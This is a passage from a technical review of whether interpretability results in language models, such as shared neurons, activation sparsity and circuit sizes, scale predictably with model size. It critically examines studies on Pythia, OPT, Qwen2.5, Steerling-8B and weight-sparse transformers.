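As with the four animals earlier, R² is high partly because the data cover a wide range. Each language curve has only three to six points. If a three-point curve has an exponent of 0.6 and an R² of 0.99, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.2 to 1.4. For the longest curve, which matches six Pythia models with six OPT models, the same exponent and R² give an interval of 0.52 to 0.68, which is narrow enough to rule out proportional growth. The other curves have similar exponents, which adds some support, though they reuse many of the same models.

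The six-point curve would also support a fairly precise extrapolation. For a pair of models with ten times as many neurons as the largest pair, which would probably mean several hundred billion parameters, the prediction interval extends about 1.5-fold in each direction. This is far narrower than the interval for the hypothetical drug with data from four species, because there are six points and the neuron counts scatter by only about 8% around their line.

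Extrapolation would be useful here because the search takes much more computation as models grow. Matching two models of about 30 billion parameters took eight graphics processors a full day, compared with half an hour for the smallest pairs. Ten times as many neurons in each model would mean a hundred times as many correlations to compute.

However, the interval assumes a linear trend, and differences in training could make the trend curve. All the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest in the study saw about 75 times fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest. If shared neurons take longer to form in large models, part of the sublinear growth is due to immaturity, as is part of a newborn's low drug clearance. Counting shared neurons at several stages of training would show whether this matters, but Dravid and colleagues leave the emergence of shared neurons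 during training to future work.

The matching rule may also become stricter as models grow, because each neuron in a pair must be the other's best match among more candidates. Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule by counting a pair if each neuron was among the other's k best matches. This produced more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1 for every k they tried. That is reassuring, though they used the same k at every model size, and increasing k with the number of neurons would test the concern more directly.

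A fixed sample of text might also undercount the shared neurons in large models if those neurons respond to rarer things. The team checked that the set of matches stabilises as the sample grows, but the only language models they checked were one pair with about 7 billion parameters each.

The one known exception to the law is DINOv3, a family of image models that shows no steady increase, even though its predecessor, DINOv2, follows the law. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features settle into neurons. The curves for other image models would not have predicted this exception, much as animal data can fail to predict the right dose of a drug that the human body eliminates by a different route.

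### Deriving the exponent from limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the law with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. A neuron that mixes many features will mix them differently in each network, so only a neuron dominated by one feature is likely to have a counterpart. The exponent follows in six steps:

1. A network with N neurons represents more than N features. Ranked by how much they help to reduce the loss, the r-th feature has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1.
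2. Each feature has an isolation score, s. In the neuron that captures the feature best, s is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else.
3. Isolating a feature is worth its importance times log(1 + s), so the returns diminish. The scores of all features can add up to at most a constant times N, because normalisation keeps the total variance of N neurons roughly proportional to N.
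4. In the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any. This means that r^(−β) / (1 + s) is the same for all of them. If r₀ is the last feature to get any isolation, then 1 + s = (r₀ / r)^β.
5. Adding up s from the first feature to r₀ gives roughly r₀^β / (β − 1). This has to equal the budget, which is proportional to N, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β).
6. A feature produces a match if s exceeds some threshold. The last feature to do so lies at a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of shared neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

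Suppose that β is 2, the budget equals N, and the threshold is 3. The sum in step 5 is then (r₀ − 1)², and the last feature above the threshold has rank r₀/2. A network of 10,000 neurons has an r₀ of 101 and about 50 shared neurons. A network of 1 million has an r₀ of 1,001 and about 500 shared neurons, so a network 100 times as large has only ten times as many. At both sizes, the ten most important features take up about nine-tenths of the budget. The number of shared neurons grows slowly because most of the extra capacity goes into further cleaning features that are already clean.

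The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure β in any real network, so they can only infer it from the exponent it is supposed to explain. They simulated pairs of networks with β set to values from 1.5 to 3, and the matching procedure recovered exponents close to 1/β. Since they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, this confirms the algebra and the matching procedure, but not that real networks allocate their capacity this way. Because β can take any value above 1, the theory can fit any exponent between 0 and 1.

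The little independent evidence about β fits the theory poorly. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries discussed earlier, the firing frequencies of ranked latents fell with slopes shallower than −1 on log-log axes. If a feature's importance were its frequency alone, β would be below 1, and the same equations would make the count grow in proportion to N. This doesn't refute the theory, because importance also depends on how much a feature helps with prediction, but it shows that the result depends on how researchers define importance.

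The derivation also assumes that there is no limit to how well a neuron can isolate a single feature. In its equations, the isolation of the most important feature grows in proportion to N. If isolation had a fixed limit, features that reached it would stop using more of the budget, the sum in step 5 would become proportional to r₀, and the count would again grow in proportion to N. The exponent therefore depends on this assumption, much as the three-quarter exponent for metabolism depends on how arteries taper. Researchers could test the assumption by measuring whether the variance of the strongest neurons keeps rising as networks grow.

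The theory also predicts that the average isolation of shared neurons grows as N^(1 − 1/β), so its exponent and the exponent for the count should add up to 1, whatever the value of β. If the count grows with an exponent of 0.6, isolation should grow with an exponent of 0.4, which is almost fivefold over the 50-fold range. Nobody can observe isolation directly in a real network, because that would require knowing all the features, so the available tests are indirect.

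### Are the shared neurons more selective?

In language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron strongly promotes a few tokens and barely affects the rest. They measured selectivity with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell-shaped distribution and high when a few values lie far from the others. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for all other neurons.

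For image models, the language model GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that most activated each neuron and judged whether a single visual feature explained them. As models grew, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest. In a separate check to test its reliability, run on 100 neurons at a time, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

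Shared neurons also respond to more specialised text in larger models. For each shared neuron in Pythia, the researchers collected the 20 passages that activated it most. As models grew, the share of code and mathematics in these passages rose, and the share of general prose and conversation fell. A sample of other neurons showed no such shift. Every Pythia model trained on the same data, so greater exposure to code can't explain the result.

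One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responded so specifically to JavaScript that researchers could use it to find JavaScript functions in a collection of code in six programming languages. They selected the functions that activated the neuron most and scored the selection by F1, which combines the proportion of selected functions that were JavaScript with the proportion of JavaScript functions that they found. The score was 0.98 out of 1. An unshared neuron, chosen from the same layer by the same procedure, scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection. The researchers chose the first neuron because it looked highly selective for JavaScript, so it isn't typical.

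We would expect shared neurons to be more selective than others, because a neuron that responds to one clear feature is easier to match. The increase with model size is more informative, but part of it could come from the matching rule if competition for the best match grows with model size and leaves only the cleanest pairs.

The evidence also doesn't suggest that the typical neuron becomes more selective. Shared neurons make up a shrinking fraction of the total, and the other neurons showed no improvement. In the capacity theory, average isolation per neuron can't rise because the total budget is proportional to N. Over the 50-fold range, shared neurons become almost five times cleaner, but their fraction of the total falls to about a fifth of its starting value, so the two changes cancel out.

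For the same reason, the exponent of 0.6 does not describe how the number of features grows. The theory assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, with most features in superposition. Dravid and colleagues add that much of a network's computation may happen in attention heads, circuits, or directions spread over many neurons, none of which this method counts. They also acknowledge that what counts as one feature depends on the level of detail. A neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is selective if the feature is "mammal", but not if it is a particular species.

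### How many neurons does it take to detect a feature?

Sparsity can refer to how few neurons are enough to detect a given feature, or to how few neurons are active on a given token. The two can change independently as models grow. (Researchers also call a network sparse if most of its connections are zero, a meaning that the next section takes up.)

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used probes to study how many neurons a feature needs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether the input has some property, such as being written in French. They limited each probe to k neurons from a single layer. If a probe with k = 1 works well on new text, the layer has a neuron that more or less tracks the property. They tested over 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million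 to 6.9 billion parameters.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but many features stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern as models grew. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and others split into finer features. Early layers tended to represent short, specific phrases with combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things, while middle layers had apparently dedicated neurons for broad contexts such as Python code.

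Splitting can make a model look less sparse on this test even when its neurons have become more selective. Suppose a small model has one neuron that fires on all French text, while a larger model has separate neurons for French nouns, verbs and other words. If nouns make up 30% of the words, the noun neuron never fires on other languages but misses 70% of the French words, so its F1 score is only 0.46. The probe would then need several neurons to identify French. For some features, Gurnee and colleagues tried to limit this problem by averaging activations over whole passages, but the average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns.

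The average trend towards sparser representation may also arise partly because larger models have more neurons to choose from. A layer of the largest model has eight times as many neurons as a layer of the smallest, so its best neuron is likely to be a better detector even if the typical neuron is no more selective. Testing the probes on new text rules out lucky fits, but it doesn't remove this advantage. An average over hand-picked features is also hard to extrapolate, because a different list could give a different trend.

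### How many neurons are active at once?

In a language model, most neurons contribute little to the processing of any one token. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how many neurons a model could skip. For each token, they skipped the neurons whose contributions fell below a cutoff, and they raised the cutoff until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) had risen by 1%. The active share is the fraction of neurons that remained.

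Measured sparsity depends heavily on how an active neuron is defined. The simplest definition counts every neuron whose output is not exactly zero. In one model with 0.8 billion parameters, the method of Luo and colleagues gave an active share 61% lower than this definition did. Benchmark scores hardly changed when they skipped the neurons their method classed as inactive, which suggests that the lower figure is more meaningful.

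They trained models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with each of two activation functions, ReLU and SiLU. An activation function is the formula that turns a neuron's summed inputs into its output. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, while SiLU is a smooth curve that lets small negative values through. They later added a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters. They tracked the active share during training and fitted curves to estimate the limit it would approach with unlimited data. The table gives these limits and the active share that the fitted ReLU curves imply after 100 billion tokens.

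| Parameters (billions) | Active share after 100 billion tokens | Limit with unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| 1.2 | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 2.4 | 9.1% | 6.5% |

With ReLU, the limiting share of active neurons stayed between 6% and 8% over a 24-fold range of model sizes. With SiLU, it fell only from 41% to 38% as the models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In allometric terms, the active share has an exponent near 0, so the number of active neurons grows almost in proportion to the total. The activation function mattered far more than size, since the active share was about five or six times as high with SiLU as with ReLU.

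The ReLU limits also show how easily a small trend can mislead. They rise at every step from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and a line through the logarithms of those five values has an R² of 0.94. The line predicts a limit of 8.1% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, with a 95% prediction interval of 7.2% to 9.1%, but the actual estimate was 6.5%. Luo and colleagues reasonably take this value as further evidence that size hardly matters, but anyone relying on the line would have extrapolated a trend that wasn't there. The interval is narrower than it should be because it ignores the uncertainty in the limits, which are estimates from fitted curves.

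Model size affects the active share more during training than at the limit. After 100 billion tokens, the largest model's active share is about 1.4 times the smallest model's, although their limits differ by only about 6%. A researcher who compared the models at that point would conclude that larger models are less sparse, when they are only further from their limits. Training also lowers the active share in ReLU models and raises it in SiLU models. Sparsity measurements in these models therefore need a correction for training, much as clearance estimates for infants need one for age.

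Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models approach the limit more slowly because there are many more ways to divide more neurons among functions. This assumes that neurons specialise in similar ways at every size. In support, they found that the distribution of firing frequencies was similar across sizes, and that a given token activated a similar share of neurons in each model. The first and last layers were exceptions.

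Firing frequencies can stay similar even as shared neurons become more selective. A neuron that fires only for JavaScript can be active as often as one that fires for a dozen unrelated rare phrases, so we can't tell from the active share whether neurons are becoming easier to interpret.

The active share can also depend on a network's shape. In 0.1-billion-parameter models, it rose with the ratio of layer width to number of layers, until that ratio reached about 114. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio nearly constant when they compared sizes, but it varies with size in many model families. In the Pythia models used for the shared-neuron curves, it rises from 64 in the smallest to 142 in the largest. If the effect also holds in larger models, the active share in such a family could rise with size because the shape has changed. The active share also varies with the kind of text. These experiments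 exclude mixture-of-experts models, in which the design fixes how much of the network each token can use.

### Models trained to be interpretable

So far, researchers have measured networks trained only to predict text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built interpretability into the training and asked whether it would improve predictably with size. They work at Guide Labs, which developed the resulting model, Steerling-8B.

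Steerling-8B splits each internal state into three parts just before its output. The first is a sum of known concepts from a library of over 33,000, which the model learns to recognise from labelled text. The second is a sum of unknown concepts, which it learns without labels, and the third is whatever remains. Because the output is a weighted sum of these parts, researchers can calculate how much each concept contributed to a prediction without training a separate dictionary afterwards.

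The team used four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts in new text.
- Independence loss is the overlap between what the known and unknown parts encode.
- Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from concepts instead of the remainder.
- Concept alignment is a score from 1 to 5, given by a language model, for how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

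They trained small models across a thousandfold range of computing power, both as next-token predictors and as diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. All four measures improved with computing power in both types. Fits to computing power alone were loose (R² between about 0.5 and 0.75), and fits that treated parameters and training tokens as separate variables were better (R² between 0.62 and 0.94). Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, and concept alignment mainly with tokens, so no single measure of size predicts all of them well.

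Madsen and colleagues then extrapolated the curves for diffusion models to Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
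| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The predictions for concept loss, contribution and alignment look very accurate, and the team deserves credit for publishing them next to the actual values. But contribution can't exceed 1 and alignment can't exceed 5, which limits how far a prediction near the top can miss. The error in contribution looks larger when measured by the share of the output left unexplained. The fit to computing power predicted 8.5%, and the actual figure was 12.4%.

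Contribution is also a weak measure of human understanding, because it counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. It would reach 1 automatically if the developers removed the remainder from the design. Alignment is closer to what people want from interpretability, and training doesn't reward it directly, so its improvement in the small models is the more interesting result.

Independence loss is the only measure for which the predictions were clearly wrong. Madsen and colleagues say that the actual value was better than predicted, which is true of the fit to computing power. But the actual value was worse than the fit to parameters and tokens predicted, at 2.5 times the predicted value. That fit extrapolated less accurately even though it had explained 94% of the variation in this measure among the small models, compared with 75% for the fit to computing power.

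The concept library stays the same at every scale, so the parts of the network that handle concepts make up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. Part of the improvement with size may come from this change in proportions. The trends may not apply to ordinary language models, which are not trained to use labelled concepts.

Independence loss was higher at one point in training than its final value of 1.55 in the table. It stayed low for most of the main run, then rose sharply in the last third to a peak of about 2.7, which is worse than either prediction. Small trial runs had shown no such rise. Madsen and colleagues attribute it to two schedules they had set in advance. One masked more of the input as training went on, and the other made the model rely increasingly on its own guesses about which concepts were present. They changed the training recipe for a further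 150 billion tokens, partly to correct this problem, and the final value comes from the model after that change.

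## Do circuits grow with the model, or does the mechanism change?

Knowing what individual neurons respond to doesn't explain how a model combines neurons and attention heads to carry out a task. For that, researchers look for circuits. When they compare a circuit from a small model with the one for the same task in a larger model, they could find any of three things:

- The larger model uses the same mechanism with about the same number of components. The explanation from the small model then carries over, and circuit size has an exponent near 0.
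- It uses the same mechanism with more components. A power law might then predict how many.
- It uses a different mechanism. Extrapolation then fails, as it does for a drug that humans eliminate by a pathway the test animals lack.

Circuit size alone can't distinguish growth from a change in mechanism, because two circuits with ten heads each may work differently. Size is also hard to measure.

### What counts as part of a circuit?

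Researchers mainly measure a circuit's size by counting its attention heads, its edges (connections that carry the output of one head or block of neurons to a later one), or the heads they must ablate before the model loses the skill. Each count depends on a cutoff, such as how much an edge must affect the output to be included.

The counts also measure different things. Ablating one head destroys a skill that depends on a chain of ten essential heads, but if the ten heads duplicate one another, a researcher may have to ablate all of them.

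Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counts heads for induction, the two-step mechanism described earlier for continuing a repeated phrase. Each test text contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, then A again, and the correct next token is B. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by what B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu ablates all heads above a selectivity threshold together. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B on 2,000 texts.

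| Selectivity threshold | Heads ablated | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0 | 4.05% | 81 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.25% | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 0% | 0 |

The circuit has 3, 6 or 11 heads, depending on the threshold. The eight heads added in going from 3 to 11 account for only five correct answers.

The low starting accuracy is a bigger problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the same model got at least 92.9% right on a copying test with a repeated phrase of five tokens. Xu is measuring the circuit on a version of the task that the model nearly always fails. When Xu ablated 11 other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. It averaged 8% over eight further random choices. Xu could not find a consistent cause. Some heads may normally interfere with copying, in which case 4% is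 a poor measure of what the circuit can do.

The count also depends on where the circuit starts. The heads in the table do only the second step of induction, and previous-token heads do the first. Xu found eight previous-token heads in Pythia-1B, none of which were among the three most selective induction heads. Ablating those eight also reduced accuracy to zero. Counting the heads for both steps would increase the circuit from 3 heads to 11.

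Xu reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and concludes that the circuits grow more slowly than the total number of heads. The two Pythia models in that comparison don't support this. At a threshold of 50, the circuit has 11 of the 384 heads (2.9%) in Pythia-410M and 3 of the 128 (2.3%) in Pythia-1B, so its size is close to proportional to the total number of heads.

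Models of similar size also differ a lot. To reduce accuracy to about 0.05%, Xu had to ablate six heads in Pythia-1B, three in OLMoE (an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token) and two in OLMo 1B, an open model with a standard architecture. A threefold difference between models that do about the same amount of computation per token makes any trend with size hard to see.

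### Is a fixed fraction of heads specialised?

Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads have an identifiable specialised role, such as attending to the previous token, whatever the model's size. This "conserved" fraction comes from three models with 124, 160 and 410 million parameters. Xu ranked each model's heads by how much their output varied with the content of the text during training, took the top 30 of 144 or the top 80 of 384, and counted those that fitted a known attention pattern.

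Both cutoffs select the top 20.8% of heads, so the fraction of heads identified as specialised could not have exceeded 20.8%. Between 81% and 93% of these top heads fitted a pattern, which works out to 17–19% of all heads. The result shows that the ranking finds specialised heads about equally well in the three models, but not how many specialised heads lie below the cutoff.

A second method avoids this limit by counting every head whose attention to the induction target exceeds a noise level. It gave about 18% in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but 26% in Pythia-1B, 27% in OLMoE and 5% in OLMo 1B. Xu accepts that the fraction is not universal and says it holds within a family and range of sizes, but the figure for Pythia-1B suggests that it doesn't hold throughout the Pythia family.

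### Why do larger models use a smaller share of their edges?

Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated search called ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, and measured the size of each circuit by counting its edges. The search starts with every edge in the model. It replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the repeated phrase. If the output hardly changes, the search removes the edge and moves on to the next. They ran this search on rare, common and mixed tokens, 15 times per model.

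On average, the circuit contained 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70M but only 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1B was an exception at 9.1%, about twice the share in the smaller Pythia-410M. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares and totals.

| Model | Heads | Total edges | Share in circuit | Edges in circuit | Circuit edges per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 8.5 |
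| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 5.9 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the exception to the shape of Pythia-1B, which has few layers and heads for its parameter count. The data support this explanation. When share is plotted against the number of parameters on log-log axes, a line through the other four models predicts a share of 3.0% for Pythia-1B, a third of the actual value. Using the number of heads instead predicts 11.8%, and using the number of edges predicts 11.2%, both within a factor of about 1.3 of the actual value. For this measure, the number of heads or edges is a better counterpart to body weight than the number of parameters.

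Growth in the total number of edges can account for much of the falling share. Each component can receive signals from every earlier one, so the total grows roughly as the square of the number of heads. Pythia-410M, for example, has three times as many heads as Pythia-1B and eight times as many edges. If every head kept the same number of useful connections, the circuit's share would fall in inverse proportion to the number of heads. This is roughly what happened, as every model's circuit has between 6 and 10 edges per head. In absolute terms, the circuit in Pythia-1.4B has more than five times as many edges as the one in Pythia-70M.

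Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical networks of heads and edges, but the layers of Pythia-1.4B are twice as wide. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have nearly identical networks and also differ in width. In both pairs, the wider model's circuit is about 35% smaller, which might suggest that wider models need fewer connections to do the same task.

However, the team chose the cutoff for removing edges separately for each model, and in both pairs it was 2.5 times higher for the wider one. That is one step on the scale they tested, and a single step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. With equal cutoffs, the wider model might well have had the larger circuit. The circuits in the wider models also reproduced the full model's output less accurately. To compare sizes fairly, researchers would have to prune every model to a circuit of the same accuracy.

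The search method can matter even more than the cutoff. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for the edges that Llama-3.2-1B needs to answer a single multiple-choice question. A standard method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, needed about 200,000 edges, or 52% of the total, to recover 60% of the model's performance. Wu and Barez then applied the same method to nine paraphrases of the question as well, and kept whichever of the ten resulting circuits worked best on the original. That circuit needed only 5,000 edges, or 1.3%.

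Keeping the best of ten circuits can raise the score by luck, but luck alone doesn't explain the result, since the best of ten random circuits of that size recovered only about 20%. In the larger Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edges recovered 40% of performance. Larger models may need more edges to answer a question, or the search may have worked less well on this model.

### Can different circuits share one mechanism?

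Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges for rare and common tokens. Researchers often take such differences as a sign of different mechanisms, but the circuits also differed between samples of equally common tokens. Based on the published overlap scores, two circuits from such samples shared about 89% of their edges in Pythia-70M but only 56% in Pythia-1.4B. The overlap was only slightly lower between circuits for tokens of different frequencies.

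The team then tested whether the differences mattered. They started from the edges that appeared in every condition and added those found in only one condition, such as rare tokens. These extra edges improved copying in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. Edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Internal activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens.

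Tests like these could be too weak to find a real difference, so the team checked them on small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests correctly detected that those models used different components for the two rules. The Pythia models therefore probably copy rare and common tokens in the same way, and the search probably picks one of many sets of edges that would work. The team did not test for differences at the level of individual features or positions in the text.

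Repeated searches agree less as models grow, so circuits from a small and a large model may look different even if both use the same mechanism. Researchers also can't transplant edges between models with different numbers of heads, so they have to compare what the components do. In all five Pythia models, the edges that appeared in every condition included most of the previous-token and induction heads. Copying in Pythia therefore seems to use the same mechanism with more components as models grow, although the exact growth rate depends on the cutoffs.

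Earlier work suggests the same for other tasks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed two circuits through training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One circuit predicts the recipient's name at the end of a sentence that introduces two people and then says one gave something to the other. The algorithm stayed stable even as the individual heads that carried it out changed. The study compared whole heads, so it could have missed differences in how they were connected.

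Keeping every edge that leaves a selected component, instead of only the edges that the search selected, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of the circuit's apparent success may then come from connections outside it.

### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's attention design predicts the concentration of its circuits better than its size does. The single-author preprint compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: choosing the right name, copying a repeated token, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many ablations were needed to cause 80% damage to each skill. Fact recall has two results, one for all the facts a model knew and one for only the facts that every model in its family knew.

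| Model | Heads | Names | Copying | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | No skill found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The number of ablations needed in the Pythia models shows no single trend with model size. The names task needs only two to five at every size. Together with the study by Tigges and colleagues, this makes it the best candidate for a mechanism that stays the same, and stays the same size, as the model grows. Copying needs slightly more ablations in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-1.4B. For facts, the number falls from 135 to 4 on one test set, but on the other it falls to 50 and then rises to 93.

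The two results for Pythia-6.9B can both be right. The model recalled 357 facts, and 80% damage would leave up to 71 of them intact. Those could be mostly the 84 easy facts that even Pythia-160M recalled. If so, four heads might be essential for the harder facts, while many heads can supply the easy ones. The apparent size of the circuit would then depend on the mix of questions.

Some of the other Pythia figures hardly describe a circuit. The 135 heads ablated in Pythia-160M, for example, are 94% of its attention heads. The finding that this model can't copy also depends on the test, because it got at least 92.9% right on the five-token version used by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

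The Qwen2.5 models needed between one and six ablations for every task. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention. An attention head matches queries against keys to select positions in the text, then copies information from the values at those positions. Each head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, whereas groups of six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 share one set of keys and values, which makes that set a bottleneck for the whole group.

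This could make circuits more concentrated, but it also changes what an ablation removes. Disabling one set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six query heads, half of those in a layer. If the six ablations for copying each disabled a different set, they affected 36 query heads, which would make the Qwen circuit larger than the one in Pythia-1.4B, where 22 heads were ablated.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. For the factual questions, the prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. OLMo 1B is a further reason for doubt, because Xu nearly eliminated its copying by ablating two heads even though it doesn't use grouped-query attention. To isolate the effect of attention type, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values.

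### Does factual recall move to the first layer?

The best candidate for a mechanism that changes with size comes from the same study. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important head for factual recall was in layer 4, but in the two larger Qwen2.5 models it was in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating all attention in layer 0 reduced factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model, but by only 36% in the 0.5B model. The most important head for names also moved, from layer 23 to layer 0. Venkatesh describes the change in factual recall as a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

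The preprint is inconsistent about what changed. In one place, the text gives eight ablations as the number needed to break factual recall in the 0.5B model, but elsewhere the text and the table both give one. The circuit moved and became more concentrated if eight is right, but only moved if one is right. The 97% and 93% drops came from ablating a single shared set of keys and values according to the text, but from ablating the whole layer according to the table.

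A simpler explanation is that ablating layer 0 damages the model in general. Every later layer depends on its output, so removing it could harm factual recall even if the facts aren't stored or retrieved there. The control ablations targeted other layers, so they don't rule this out.

Xu ran a more useful check on a model with 51 million parameters, trained to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. Ablating the four circuit heads in layer 0 cut retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15%, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer cut retrieval accuracy to 13% but raised the loss to 3.96. Measuring Qwen2.5's loss on ordinary text in the same way would show how much of the effect in that model was specific to facts.

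The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests more than general damage. Ablating its top head moved the model from favouring the correct name by 1.37 on a log scale to favouring the wrong name by 1.03. A model with badly scrambled inputs would more likely show little preference either way. In the 7B model, the preference fell almost to zero, which fits either explanation.

Even a real change in location might not be caused by size. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with different random starting values. In one run, the heads identified for retrieval were all in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three layers. With only one training run per model size, nobody can tell whether the difference between Qwen2.5-0.5B and the larger models in its family comes from size or chance.

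A circuit can move to another layer and still work the same way. To show that the mechanism changed, researchers would need to show that the heads in layer 4 and layer 0 work differently, for example by copying different information or depending on different earlier components. Until they do, factual recall in Qwen2.5 is only a possible case of a different mechanism.

### Do models with fewer connections have simpler circuits?

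Finding the components of a circuit is often easier than understanding them. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components represented.

One response is to train models whose circuits are simpler to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

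They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and other small units that still reached a fixed loss when everything else was held at its average activation. They then counted the edges, which are the non-zero weights connecting those units. These edges are much finer than the ones in the Pythia study, which connect whole heads and blocks of neurons, so the two counts aren't comparable.

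The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Increasing the model's width improved this trade-off, so a larger model could have smaller circuits at the same loss. Widening the models while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. This is the only evidence in this section that circuits for fixed tasks can shrink as models grow, and it applies to models trained under the unusual constraint that most of their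 weights are zero.

Part of the improvement follows from the design. If a model gets wider without gaining non-zero weights, each neuron has fewer connections on average, so a circuit with the same number of neurons would tend to have fewer edges even if its mechanism stayed the same. Reporting the number of neurons as well as edges would help separate this effect from a change in mechanism.

The approach is also far from practical for the largest models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. They chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each.

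One of those circuits led to an unusually good test of whether two models share a mechanism. The circuit determines whether a list in Python code is nested inside another list, and so whether the model should close it with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting.

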